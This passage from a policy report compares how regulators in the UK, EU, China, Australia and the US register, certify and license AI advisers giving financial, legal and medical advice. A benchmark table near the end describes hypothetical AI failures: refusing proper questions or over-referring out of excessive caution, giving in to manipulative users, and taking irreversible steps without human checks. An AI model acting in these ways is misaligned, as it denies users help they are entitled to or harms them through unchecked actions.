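The UK uses licensing, and a firm that carries on a regulated financial activity without authorisation or an exemption commits a crime. Before authorising a firm, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) examines its finances, managers and business model. Authorised advisers need capital and professional indemnity insurance. Their clients can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service and may get compensation from an industry-funded scheme if the firm fails. These rules address the risk that a small firm cannot pay for the harm it causes, which SEC registration largely does not address. Like the SEC, however, the FCA approves the firm and not a version of its software.

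*The Mills Review* (2026), a report to the FCA on AI in retail finance, explains that regulated advice involves a personal recommendation based on someone's circumstances. Only about 9% of consumers use traditional advice of this kind. Since April 2026, firms with a new permission have also been able to offer *targeted support*, recommendations designed for groups of people with common characteristics. For example, a pension provider might tell customers who are drawing down their savings very quickly that people in their position should consider withdrawing more slowly. The provider does not have to analyse each customer's finances as a full adviser would. By July, 13 firms had applied for the permission, up from seven in March, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA reveals 13 firms applied for targeted support authorisation* (2026).

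On the FCA's current view, a general-purpose chatbot can go further than targeted support without any permission. In its March 2026 report on the limits of its remit, the FCA said that people who use ChatGPT or Claude for financial decisions are not receiving regulated advice, because these tools are not set up for that purpose. A language model deployed specifically to give financial advice probably does need authorisation, so a company faces heavier rules if it states that purpose, as with medical devices.

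The FCA's position is convenient but hard to reconcile with the usual meaning of regulated advice. A chatbot that recommends a particular fund to a 58-year-old because of her savings and retirement date has based its recommendation on her circumstances. Fatchett, in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, argues that the position deserves serious scrutiny. Mills is more cautious, but warns that chatbots may provide support that resembles advice outside the rules while regulated firms complain that they cannot offer anything similar. An authorised firm may give personal advice through AI if it holds the right permission and meets the suitability rules, so that complaint is partly about cost.

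Mills recommended that the FCA review general-purpose models outside its remit within three to six months, by early January 2027 at the latest. The review could lead to new guidance, a request to the government to widen the FCA's remit, or no change. The FCA's chief executive had already raised the subject with the Treasury in April, and the two bodies agreed to study it together, according to HM Treasury (2026). But in October Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, ruled out advocating new legislation on AI, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026).

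For now, the FCA is asking developers for disclaimers. Jessica Rusu, its chief data officer, made the request in an October speech but set no deadline, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). In an FCA-commissioned survey of 5,026 consumers, only 40% recognised that someone who took investment advice from a general-purpose AI tool would have no formal route to redress. A disclaimer could raise that percentage, but it would not give users access to an ombudsman.

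The rules are clearer for AI systems that act as well as give advice. In November the FCA published expectations for AI agents, which can move money or make investments on a user's behalf. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that some agents will need authorisation at launch and others may need it later as they develop. A developer could therefore come to need authorisation after an update that lets its chatbot place the trades it recommends.

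### The FCA's testing schemes

The FCA runs two schemes for firms that want help with AI. Its Supercharged Sandbox is for firms that are still experimenting, and AI Live Testing is for firms ready to use a system with real customers. A company called Advai provides technical help for AI Live Testing. That scheme's second group of firms was due to begin testing in April 2026, according to the FCA (2025).

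AI featured in 37% of applications for help from the FCA's innovation services, up from 31% in 2025, according to the FCA's *What we're learning from firms engaging with our innovation services* (2026). Mills wants the FCA to become able to assess AI models itself, rather than rely on what firms and developers tell it, but he advises against turning this into a certification function. The FCA could then learn a great deal about an adviser's weaknesses without issuing a pass or fail that consumers could use.

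In October the FCA published examples of good and poor practice, drawn partly from these schemes and partly from supervision. The examples add no new requirements, but law firms expect tougher enforcement because the regulator has found failings in the use of AI at more than 200 financial companies, according to Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*. Although that count covers AI in general and not only advice, it suggests that supervision is finding problems that authorisation did not prevent.

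### Australia's wider definition

Australia also licenses firms, but its definition of advice depends less on what the provider intended. A recommendation counts as financial product advice if someone could reasonably regard it as intended to influence a decision about a financial product. It counts as personal advice if the provider considered the client's circumstances, or if a reasonable person might expect the provider to have done so. If a general-purpose chatbot asks about someone's savings and then names a fund, its answer would probably meet both definitions, whatever its terms of service say.

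The Australian Securities and Investments Commission also asks more about the software. In its 2016 guidance on digital advice, Regulatory Guide 255, it expects a licensed firm to have someone who understands the algorithm, a documented plan for testing it, and controls over changes. The firm should be able to suspend the service if it finds an error likely to cause losses. The regulator still licenses the firm and does not run the tests itself. But an examiner who visits can ask for the test results, so the regulator can identify a firm that has none before any client loses money.

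### What a public register tells clients

American investors can look up a broker's or adviser's record for free online. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, used these records to follow everyone in the American industry, about 1.2 million people, from 2005 to 2015. Most were brokers, many of whom also gave investment advice. The records include regulatory sanctions, criminal cases, dismissals after allegations of misconduct, and customer disputes that ended in a settlement or award.

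About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms the share was above 15%. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. At that rate, the 7% would account for about 35% of new misconduct. A client who used the register to avoid everyone with a record would cut her risk by roughly 30%, but about two-thirds of new misconduct comes from advisers with clean records.

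Many clients evidently do not check advisers' records. About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those found work in the industry again within a year, often at firms that already employed more offenders. Misconduct was more common at firms serving retail customers, and in counties with more elderly and less educated people. Egan, Matvos and Seru suggest that some firms specialise in clients who don't look at the records, while others use a clean reputation to attract careful clients. The study cannot show how much a register reduces misconduct, since every adviser in it was on one. Employers may also use the records more than clients do, which could explain some of the dismissals.

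A register of AI advisers would have one advantage over a register of people. A fault at one firm may affect every client in the same way, so a single entry could warn them all. But someone has to find and report the fault before the register can list it. Most of the misconduct in the American records came to light because a customer complained, an employer acted or a regulator investigated. A Betterment client who looked the firm up in 2018 would have found nothing about the coding errors, because the SEC did not publish its findings until 2023.

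## What can notification, registration and certification achieve?

Notification, registration and certification let a start-up open without persuading an official that its advice is good. They are therefore much cheaper than a licence, but none of them reliably keeps a bad adviser off the market. Their value depends mostly on whether someone uses the information they produce.

### Notification

The EU's cosmetics rules show notification working well. A company must enter each product in a central database before selling it, with a contact address and details of its ingredients. No official approves the entry. But if a child swallows nail polish remover, a poison centre can look up what it contains.

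American rules on dietary supplements have worked less well. A company that claims its product "supports immunity" must notify the FDA within 30 days of first selling it. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department examined 127 supplements and found that the FDA could not readily tell whether their makers had filed these notices. A fifth of the labels made prohibited claims about disease.

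For the tenant chatbot, a useful notice would give the company's name, the field it advises on, a contact for complaints and the language model it uses. Filling in the form might take an hour. The requirement would stop only firms that are unwilling to identify themselves, and the regulator would have to search for those that never filed. An incentive to file can help, such as the legal defence Utah offers to suppliers of mental health chatbots who file a safety policy. Even an accurate notice soon goes out of date unless the firm must file again when it changes its model.

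### The EU's register

The EU's AI Act requires more than a notice, but only for "high-risk" systems. Under the Act, a system's provider is the company that markets it under its own name, so the start-up would be a provider even though it rents its model. Providers must register high-risk systems in a mostly public EU database before launch. On its trial site for the database, the European Commission asks providers to prove their identity and supply instructions for use and a declaration that the system meets the Act's requirements. Private businesses that only use someone else's system don't have to register.

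The registration form costs little to file, but the work needed to declare compliance can be expensive. The provider has to manage risks, document and test the system, keep logs and arrange human oversight. Providers assess their own compliance for most systems on the high-risk list, so registration does not mean that an official has examined the product. If the declaration is false, a regulator can order the provider to fix the system or withdraw it.

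A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs a third-party assessment under other EU law, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains. This covers many medical devices. A system can also be high-risk because its purpose is listed in the Act's third annex. Only systems on that list go into the database, so an AI insulin adviser could be high-risk without appearing there. Its maker would still have to enter it in the EU's separate database of medical devices.

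The table compares the four kinds of advice with the list, mostly following the interpretation in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

| Advice | Nearest uses on the high-risk list | Uses outside the list |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | Triage of emergency patients | Answering everyday questions about symptoms or medicines |
| Mental health | Inferring emotions from biometric data, such as a voice | Responding to what a user types |
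| Legal | Helping a judge or dispute-resolution body interpret or apply the law | Helping the parties or their lawyers; answering questions on a court's website |
| Financial | Scoring a person's credit; pricing their life or health insurance | Checking whether a product suits a customer; helping someone complete a loan application |

The list mainly covers decisions that institutions make about people, and leaves out most of the advice people get for themselves. A tool that drafts a small claims judgment for a judge counts as high-risk, but a chatbot that drafts a tenant's claim does not. This makes some sense, because a judgment binds the tenant, while she can ignore a chatbot. But if the chatbot wrongly tells her she has no case and she believes it, she won't take the claim to court.

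On paper, the draft guidelines treat general-purpose chatbots more strictly than American device rules or the FCA do. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads the guidelines as presuming that a broadly marketed system has high-risk purposes unless its provider clearly excludes them in all the relevant documents. An exclusion in the terms of service alone may not be enough. This changes little for advice, however. A developer might have to register its chatbot because employers could use it to rank job applicants, but not because tenants ask it about their leases.

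The register is also delayed. The rules for systems on the list were due to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed this to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The duty to register depends on the same classification, so in practice it will be delayed too. Systems already on sale by those dates are exempt from most of the new rules until their design changes significantly. Replacing the language model would probably count as such a change, which gives companies a reason to keep an old model.

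The European Commission's *Article 49* requires providers to register a system that is on the list even if they conclude that it poses no significant risk, perhaps because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The Commission had proposed dropping this duty, but the European Parliament and Council kept it as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" and shortened the form. Providers no longer have to summarise why they qualify for the exemption or name the countries where they sell the system. Officials will be able to see in the database who has claimed an exemption, but will have to ask for the reasons.

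For most AI advisers, the Act's main requirement is therefore disclosure. The law firm Cobalt notes that, under transparency rules that have applied since 2 August 2026, users must be able to tell they are dealing with an AI. Like the Texas disclaimer for legal software, this disclosure doesn't help users judge the answer.

### China's filing system

China's system for generative AI is nominally a filing requirement, but for many companies it works as a licence because they cannot lawfully launch until the filing succeeds. Since August 2023, companies have had to submit a filing for any public service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, a category that officials interpret broadly enough to include most chatbots. The filing includes a security self-assessment, the user agreement, the company's rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test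 questions. The provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China reviews the filing and tests the model before passing the case to the national office. Companies have described several rounds of testing over months.

The official list had 302 services at the end of 2024 and 346 three months later, and it has grown since. A company that builds on a model someone else has already filed can usually complete a lighter registration with the provincial office. The tenant start-up would probably take this route, so much of its regulatory burden would depend on which developer it chose.

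The tests are more specific than anything in the EU's register. A 2024 technical standard specifies a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of those sampled. Separate tests check whether the model refuses questions it should refuse and answers those it should answer.

Most of these risks concern political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and other people's rights. Two concern inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services, including medical information and psychological counselling. The standard requires at least 20 questions on each, so the 2,000-question bank may contain only 40 on these two risks. A service could fail all 40 and still score 98%, well above the pass mark. China has shown that a state can test hundreds of chatbots before launch, but its tests provide little evidence of whether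 the advice is good.

### What a certificate covers

Certification can, in principle, test the quality of advice directly. For example, an assessor could give a chatbot 500 realistic tenancy problems and have housing lawyers mark the answers. The best-known AI certificate does not test the quality of advice directly.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Committees of experts, many from industry, wrote it, and two standards bodies published it in December 2023. Guha and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping one engineer involved in standards work can cost a company more than $300,000 a year, which few tenants' groups could afford.

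To get the certificate, a company must assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, set objectives, check whether it is meeting them and correct what goes wrong. Neither standards body issues certificates, so the company hires a certification firm, which audits it and returns for regular checks. A small deployer could easily spend tens of thousands of dollars on the auditor, consultants and staff time.

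Suppose the start-up decides that its chatbot should answer 80% of eviction questions correctly. It measures accuracy every month, records the results and investigates when the figure drops. An auditor may be satisfied with this process even though one answer in five is wrong, because the standard does not set a minimum accuracy for legal advice. A regulator can usefully infer from the certificate that the company probably keeps records and has someone responsible for problems. But a tenant who sees the certificate on a website may reasonably think that an expert has checked the answers.

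She learns even less from a developer's certificate. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained one, but the certificate covers Anthropic's own management. A start-up that pays to use Anthropic's model has its own instructions, library and complaints process, which no auditor has examined.

Health certification has a similar focus on organisations. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published guidance on using AI responsibly. They also announced plans for a voluntary certification. URAC, another accreditor, launched a programme that year with separate tracks for developers and for healthcare organisations that use AI. Schemes like these may help a hospital choose and monitor its tools, but a patient who uses a chatbot at home has no hospital to do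 this for her. A deployer that sells only to the public has little reason to apply unless customers look for certification.

Weak certification can also attract untrustworthy applicants, because a mark that is easy to get is most useful to companies that customers would otherwise distrust. Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* examined privacy seals on websites in the 2000s. Sites with the best-known seal, TRUSTe, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. A competing scheme with somewhat stricter requirements did better.

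### Who pays the assessor

An assessor that depends on its client for future work has a reason to be lenient. In an Indian trial that Guha and colleagues cite, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned pollution auditors to some factories, paid them from a central pool and had inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully than auditors whom the factories chose and paid, and the factories they audited then polluted less. A regulator could do the same for AI advisers by collecting fees from deployers and assigning the assessors itself.

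Assessors also need access to be independent. HireVue, which sells hiring software, advertised that it had passed a civil rights audit, but Guha and colleagues report that the company appears to have severely limited the audit's scope. Anyone who wanted to read the audit had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. A chatbot's assessor should be free to choose the questions and test the version the public uses.

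The White House's Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, will be an early test of outside auditing for AI developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know the standards. Because the audits cover a developer's controls, they may not reach the instructions and data that a deployer adds. They could still help a start-up if the auditors find a fault in the model it rents and someone tells the start-up.

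### Are these obstacles fatal?

Guha and colleagues argue that disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing all face technical and institutional obstacles:

- Disclosure may require information that companies can't collect and officials can't verify.
- Registration may use criteria that don't track risk, and it can overwhelm the agency that runs it.
- Licensing needs standards that work across many uses, and an agency able to supervise the licence holders.
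- Auditing needs agreed measures of quality, and auditors who are competent and independent.

They also warn that heavy requirements of any kind favour large companies.

The EU's experience supports much of this. Guha and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that the AI Act relied on standards bodies that work slowly. They compared this with automated fingerprint matching, which American agencies began researching in 1967, although a standard on fingerprint ridges followed only in 1986. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council cited late standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. The high-risk list also illustrates the problem with criteria, since it leaves out most advice to the public.

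China is a partial counterexample, because its officials have agreed on measures and applied them to hundreds of services. But measuring whether a chatbot gives a depressed user good support is technically harder than screening for content that the state wants to control.

The critique of registration is weaker for deployers, because much of it concerns registers of models. Guha and colleagues worried that there would be too many models to register, since Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, already hosted more than 120,000. They also doubted that officials could determine which models have dangerous capabilities. A register of companies that offer the public advice on health, law or money would be far shorter, and a company usually knows whether it sells such a service. General-purpose chatbots are again the difficult case. A legislature could require companies to register any chatbot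 above a certain number of users, since only a few companies run one that large.

Checking the entries is a more serious problem. Guha and colleagues describe the American register of clinical trials, where one study found that almost 55% of sampled trials broke the reporting rules. Officials could have imposed penalties of thousands of dollars a day but avoided doing so. The SEC similarly failed to check whether internet-only advisers had a working website. A register of AI advisers should therefore mostly record facts that an official can confirm quickly, such as the company's identity, its insurance, its complaints contact and the model it uses. Claims about accuracy would take far more work to verify, and an unverified figure on an official list could mislead people.

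Registration can do some good even without much checking. Guha and colleagues cite evidence that hedge funds misreported less after they had to register. Guha and colleagues also suggest that developers could register their tests in advance, including the data and measures they plan to use. Requiring the same of deployers would make it harder for them to run ten tests and publish only the best result.

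### A list to work from

Despite this critique, the same researchers want the government to know more about AI. Their brief for Stanford HAI favours reporting of harmful incidents and third-party audits with government oversight. Both would work better with a register. For example, if three people report bad advice from "RentHelper", "Rent Helper Pro" and a chatbot on a landlord's website, and one company makes all three products, a register lets an official connect the reports. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) points out that no system yet tracks AI harms, so the reported cases are only a minimum.

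A register also helps a regulator warn deployers. If a developer discovers that an update has made its model more likely to reassure people with chest pain, the regulator needs to find every health service running that version. The developer may know its direct customers but not the services that buy access through them. If the register records each service's model, the regulator can contact all the registered services the same day, and can order a recall if a deployer doesn't act. This works only if deployers update their entries whenever they change models, which would take a few minutes.

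Sampling may be the most valuable use of a list of services. For example, a regulator could pick 100 services at random from a list of 400 that give legal advice, and ask each the same questions about eviction deadlines. If ten gave dangerously wrong answers, the regulator could estimate that about 10% of the services on the list have this fault, give or take five percentage points. Testing only the services that people complain about could not produce this estimate, because many users never learn that the advice was wrong.

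## Can an AI adviser be examined and licensed like a professional?

A register lets a regulator test AI advisers that people are already using. Two groups of American health policy researchers have proposed requiring clinical AI to pass tests earlier, under a licence modelled on a doctor's. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra, 2025) makes the general case for such a licence. *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel, 2026) applies the idea to systems that decide on care without a clinician reviewing each case.

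Both groups think device review suits a product that does one job and stays the same, such as software that classifies lung lesions. *From Software to Practitioner* (Dattani, 2025) summarises why a general language model fits this kind of review badly. The developer updates the model often, while the FDA's rules assume a fairly fixed algorithm. The model can interpret a scan, suggest a dose and counsel a patient, so nobody can list every use on a label. One company may build the model, another may adapt it and others may add plug-ins, so it is unclear who is accountable.

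Medical boards already license people whose work is too broad to test in full and whose abilities change over time. No examiner can test a trainee on every patient she will meet, so the board tests a sample of her knowledge, other doctors observe her work, and her licence covers a whole field. She keeps learning once licensed, and the board can discipline her if she does badly. Bressman and colleagues add that today's worries about AI resemble those of the late nineteenth century, when the public faced quack remedies and unevenly trained doctors.

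This argument strongly supports testing a sample of a system's abilities and monitoring it afterwards. It gives less reason to move AI out of device law, because the FDA could test devices this way too, and in August 2026 the agency began asking how to do so.

### From examination to discipline

Bergman described the process to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, using the example of a rural clinic that has lost most of its doctors. The AI first takes all three parts of the US Medical Licensing Examination and any relevant specialist exams, and must score at least as well as the median recent human candidate. It then works in the clinic under supervision, as a newly qualified doctor does, while clinicians review a set number of its cases. If it does well, it gets a licence for a defined scope in that setting. The licence might allow it to take histories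 and recommend next steps, but not to prescribe without a clinician. The licence runs out after a year or two unless the regulator renews it.

The exam is the weakest stage. AI already passes medical exams but is much worse at knowing when to ask for help, according to STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (2026). An essay on the Utah pilot, carried by Penn LDI, says board-style exams are no longer a meaningful benchmark. Written exams work for people partly because their abilities tend to develop together. A trainee who knows the right dose for a feverish child has probably also learned to notice when the child is dangerously ill, but an AI may know the dose without being able to recognise the danger. Liam McCoy, a neurology resident and AI ethicist, calls this a "fragile frontier" in a Medscape article reproduced as Awesome Capital's *Should The FDA Require “Clinical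 Licensure” of AI Tools For Doctors?* (2026). He wants tests designed for AI instead of adapted board exams.

Licensing therefore has to rely mainly on supervised practice. Bressman and colleagues propose holding it in accredited "implementation centers", which are health systems with experience of AI. After that, each hospital's committee would decide which licensed functions to allow on its site, and could switch the system off. The developer would rerun updated benchmarks every year and report clinical results. A disciplinary board would take complaints and could put a system on probation, order a patch, or suspend or revoke the licence. It would also keep a public database of disciplined models, according to Penn LDI's table of the proposal.

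Liability would shift towards the developer as the AI gained autonomy. The supervising clinician and the institution would be liable under a restricted licence or for riskier functions, and the developer would be liable where the AI works more independently on lower-risk functions. This gives a developer a reason to test carefully before asking for more autonomy, but the developer could also avoid liability by never asking. It could sell the product as supervised and name a clinician as responsible for every decision, leaving the liability with someone who has twenty seconds to check each case. To prevent this, the licence would have to define supervision by what the clinician actually does.

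Most of these safeguards also depend on a hospital or clinic. A woman who asks a chatbot about her chest pain at home has no supervising clinician, and no committee has checked how the system performs on patients like her. The chatbot's deployer would have to pay for the supervision and the review, or the regulator would have to do without them.

### The editors' objections

In an accompanying editorial, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) welcomed the proposal as "a clever thought experiment" and found it more flexible than current regulation, but thought it left critical details open. Somebody would still have to assess a model's potential for harm before anyone used it, so some central regulation would probably remain. They called responsibility for the AI's decisions, and liability for its errors, "a thorny question",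 and doubted whether a body like a medical board could acquire the necessary expertise in AI.

There is little real disagreement about central regulation. Bressman and colleagues would let the FDA keep its role before launch, so developers would not have to apply to 50 states. Ideally, they would also add a federal digital licensing board. Their sliding scale partly settles liability, but it leaves open who pays if a high-risk function runs without supervision, perhaps because they would not license such a function yet.

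Expertise is harder to secure. Bergman wants Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees, whose certification would bind the states. The fees could pay for specialists, whereas Utah's AI office had five staff when it was supervising its first pilots. Bressman conceded to Medscape that there were "a lot of details to figure out". He thought stronger oversight after release was perhaps the most important part.

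### The Cicero Institute's model act

*The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), from the Cicero Institute, an American think tank, proposes a licence that a state could adopt without waiting for Congress. Its August version would license a company as a new type of healthcare provider. Whether the company needs a licence depends on how independently its AI acts and on the patient's condition.

| Patient's condition | AI gives information | AI suggests what to do | AI acts under supervision | AI acts alone |
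|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt, unless it orders drugs, tests or devices | Licence |
| Chronic or non-critical | Exempt | Exempt | Licence | Licence |
| Critical or time-sensitive | Exempt | Licence, if people reasonably rely on it in place of professional judgment | Licence | Licence |

Most chatbots the public uses now would fall in the exempt columns. The act therefore mainly lets companies do more, such as prescribe and bill insurers, and places few new limits on advice.

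An applicant must show that it has malpractice insurance (the act's example is $1 million per claim and $3 million in total) and a bond of at least $50,000. Supervised and autonomous services also need a medical director. The state has 30 days to say whether the application is complete and then 90 days to decide, with a possible 30-day extension for ethical review. If the state misses the deadline, the company automatically gets a provisional licence, as long as it swears that it meets the minimum requirements. That licence lasts 90 days or until the state decides. The deadline protects applicants from needless delay, but an understaffed agency could have to choose between refusing an application hastily and letting an unexamined service open.

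A new licence is normally provisional for two years, but a company that clearly meets the benchmarks can ask for a full one sooner. During the provisional period, the state can limit where the service operates, how many patients it has and what it treats, and can require physicians to check its decisions. To get a full licence, the service must perform at least as well as a reasonably careful human in the same specialty.

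The limits on place and numbers have a large exception. With a physician's referral or attestation, the service can treat anyone who has several chronic conditions, lives in an area short of health professionals or cannot see a suitable clinician soon enough. These patients may have the most to gain, but a wrong answer could also hurt them most. The cap is meant to contain early mistakes, yet with this exception it would mostly limit use by healthier people.

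The act also caps the damages that provisional licensees owe for non-economic harm, such as pain or loss of sight, if they substantially comply with it. Each state would set its own cap. A patient could still recover her medical bills and lost earnings in full, and the cap would not cover gross negligence. The cap would hurt retired people most, because they have few earnings to lose, and it would apply in the years when least is known about the service. The insurance and bond deal with thinly funded start-ups better than Utah's willingness to let a company insure itself, but with a cap even a well-insured company would not pay for all the harm its errors cause.

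As of early December 2026, no state was known to have enacted the act. The text also appears as the *Clinical AI Services Act* of the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which may help it spread because ALEC circulates model bills among state legislators. PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back* describes growing interest in licensing clinical AI. Utah's pilots are the closest thing in operation, but they do not create a licence for AI. Bergman would prefer states to leave competence to a federal body and concentrate on scope, supervision and enforcement.

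### The FDA's competency assessment

On 18 August 2026, a day after Cicero published its revised act, the FDA released a discussion paper that draws on the same analogy, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper says it is neither draft nor final guidance and sets no expectations for applications. It leaves open whether the agency has the legal power to do what it describes. The FDA took comments until 19 October. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away.

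The paper places each function of a device on a grid. One axis measures how independently the function acts, from giving neutral information to directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The other measures how badly a wrong output could hurt someone who relies on it. The table compares how the FDA treats three functions, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), with how Cicero's act would apply to them.

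| Function | Place on the FDA's grid | Under Cicero's act |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash | Low: a wrong answer does limited harm | Exempt |
| Tells a patient how to adjust her long-acting insulin | High: it directs action, and a wrong dose could be severe | Probably exempt, as advice on a chronic condition |
| Prescribes antibiotics by itself for confirmed strep throat | Far along the independence axis, but lower risk than starting stroke treatment by itself | Licence |

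Cicero's tiers are flawed because they depend on how urgent the patient's condition is, while the FDA's grid depends on what happens if the AI is wrong. In the insulin example, a woman with stable diabetes is in no immediate danger until she takes ten times the right dose. Federal device law could still apply to the insulin adviser even if a state exempted it. The FDA also judges an output by what it does, so adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction doesn't make it neutral information. It may rate a function as riskier if patients use it directly, because they are less able to check the answer.

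The device would then go through benchmarking, a large number of standard tests without real patients. The FDA lists ten elements and would choose among them based on the device's purpose and risk. The failures below are illustrative.

| Area | What the test covers | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising danger and escalating | Reassures a patient whose symptoms are getting worse |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Gives in to a manipulative user, or refuses a proper question |
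| Safety | Expressing uncertainty and deferring | Sounds sure about outdated evidence |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge | Misses a dangerous drug interaction |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Settles on a diagnosis too early |
| Clinical proficiency | Calculation | Accepts an impossible weight and doses by it |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Gives instructions the patient can't follow |
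| Generalisability | Robustness | Changes its answer when the user rewords the question |
| Generalisability | Different groups of patients | Does worse with certain accents |
| Agentic systems only | Planning and using tools | Takes an irreversible step without a human check |

This exam is much better than the one for human doctors, mainly because it tests behaviour that examiners usually take for granted in people. It also penalises excessive caution. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that sending too many people for care counts as harm because it wastes resources, causes anxiety and erodes trust.

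Because benchmarks can miss what happens with real users, the FDA adds *clinical confirmation*, in five forms of roughly increasing rigour. A company can:

- run the device on past patients' data
- run it alongside real care with its outputs hidden from everyone treating the patient
- have trained actors play patients
- ask clinicians to judge its handling of real cases
- carry out a prospective study, possibly a randomised trial

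Not every device would need the last of these. For open-ended answers, the comparison might be the consensus of a panel of clinicians or the performance of a median clinician. The law firm WSGR notes that the FDA is also asking whether to compare some devices with the care a patient would otherwise get, which may be a long wait or nothing. That choice could decide the result, because a symptom adviser that is worse than a median doctor may still be better than no advice.

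All these tests apply to the finished product, not the bare model, because a deployer's instructions, medical library, safeguards and screen design can all change the answers. A model that reliably recognises a heart attack may fail to do so if a start-up instructs it to keep replies short and cheerful. UpDoc's clearance involved no clinical testing. Under this approach, the FDA could have asked whether the calculator received the right glucose reading from actors with unclear speech.

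In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) objects that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are largely new names for verification and validation, which device makers already do. Lenz also points out that the paper doesn't explain how a company should define what a generative device is supposed to do, although the pass marks depend on it. Both criticisms seem right, but the overlap also helps the FDA because it suggests that much of a professional-style examination would fit within existing device review. Covington raises a bigger gap for the public, which is that the grid does not settle which health chatbots are devices, so a general-purpose chatbot could avoid the exam.

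### What a licence assumes about a person

An exam score is only part of the reason to trust a licensed doctor. By the time she qualifies, teachers and colleagues have seen whether she admits mistakes, stays late for a frightened patient or covers up a missed test. A supervised trial can provide some of this evidence for an AI. It can also be more thorough in one respect, because supervisors see only a small part of a trainee's work but can read every conversation an AI has and put the same case to it in 200 different ways. They still have to think of the right cases, because they can't assume an AI understands the things nobody tests, as they usually can with a trainee. One example is that a patient who jokes about dying may be serious.

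A licence also assumes that the person who passed the exam is the same person who later practises. Doctors forget things and burn out, but they seldom change overnight, as an AI can when its model is updated. A deployer can keep the AI's behaviour the same only if it controls the model version, and a deployer that rents its model often does not.

The fear of losing a career is the hardest part of professional licensing to replace for an AI adviser. An American doctor has typically spent more than a decade in education and training, and loses most of the value of that investment if a board revokes her licence. Revoking an AI's licence reduces the company's revenue. This would deter a company with one profitable product, but would be a weak deterrent for a start-up that is about to run out of money or a large developer that earns little of its income from the product. The owners could also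 reopen under another name.

Regulators can still put someone's career at stake by making named people answerable for an AI adviser. The Solicitors Regulation Authority did so with Garfield.Law, whose solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces and could lose their right to practise. Under Cicero's act, by contrast, a company must have a medical director, but her appointment alone does not make her professionally liable for the AI's outputs or count as practising medicine in each case. The act does require criminal background checks on her and on anyone who owns at least a tenth of the company. These checks would stop some bad owners but give an honest director little reason to delay a launch.

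### Who holds the licence, and what an update does to it

Suppose a start-up rents a general model and turns it into an adviser for heart patients. Under Bressman and colleagues' proposal, the base model's developer would hold the core licence, as CHLPI's *FDA approval for AI isn’t working. What about medical licenses instead?* describes. Cicero would license the company that operates the service, here the start-up. The FDA would test the start-up's finished device. Bergman, too, places the risk at the point of deployment.

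If developers were licensed, a regulator could examine a model's medical knowledge once, even if 50 start-ups rent it. But that examination would miss problems a start-up introduces, such as an instruction to be cheerful that leads the model to play down symptoms of a heart attack. If only the start-up holds a licence, the regulator examines the product people use but relies on a company that cannot see how the model works or control when it changes.

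It is probably better for the deployer to hold the licence and pass the exam, and for the developer to supply evidence about the model. The FDA has suggested a voluntary version of this, in which a developer would file confidential information with the agency and let device makers refer to it. The file could cover training data, known failures in healthcare and promises to give notice of updates. Filing would not authorise the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), so each device maker would still have to prove its own product safe. Developers have little incentive to disclose this information unless their customers insist, and small start-ups have little bargaining power. A regulator that wants the information may have to require it from any developer that knowingly sells to licensed advisers.

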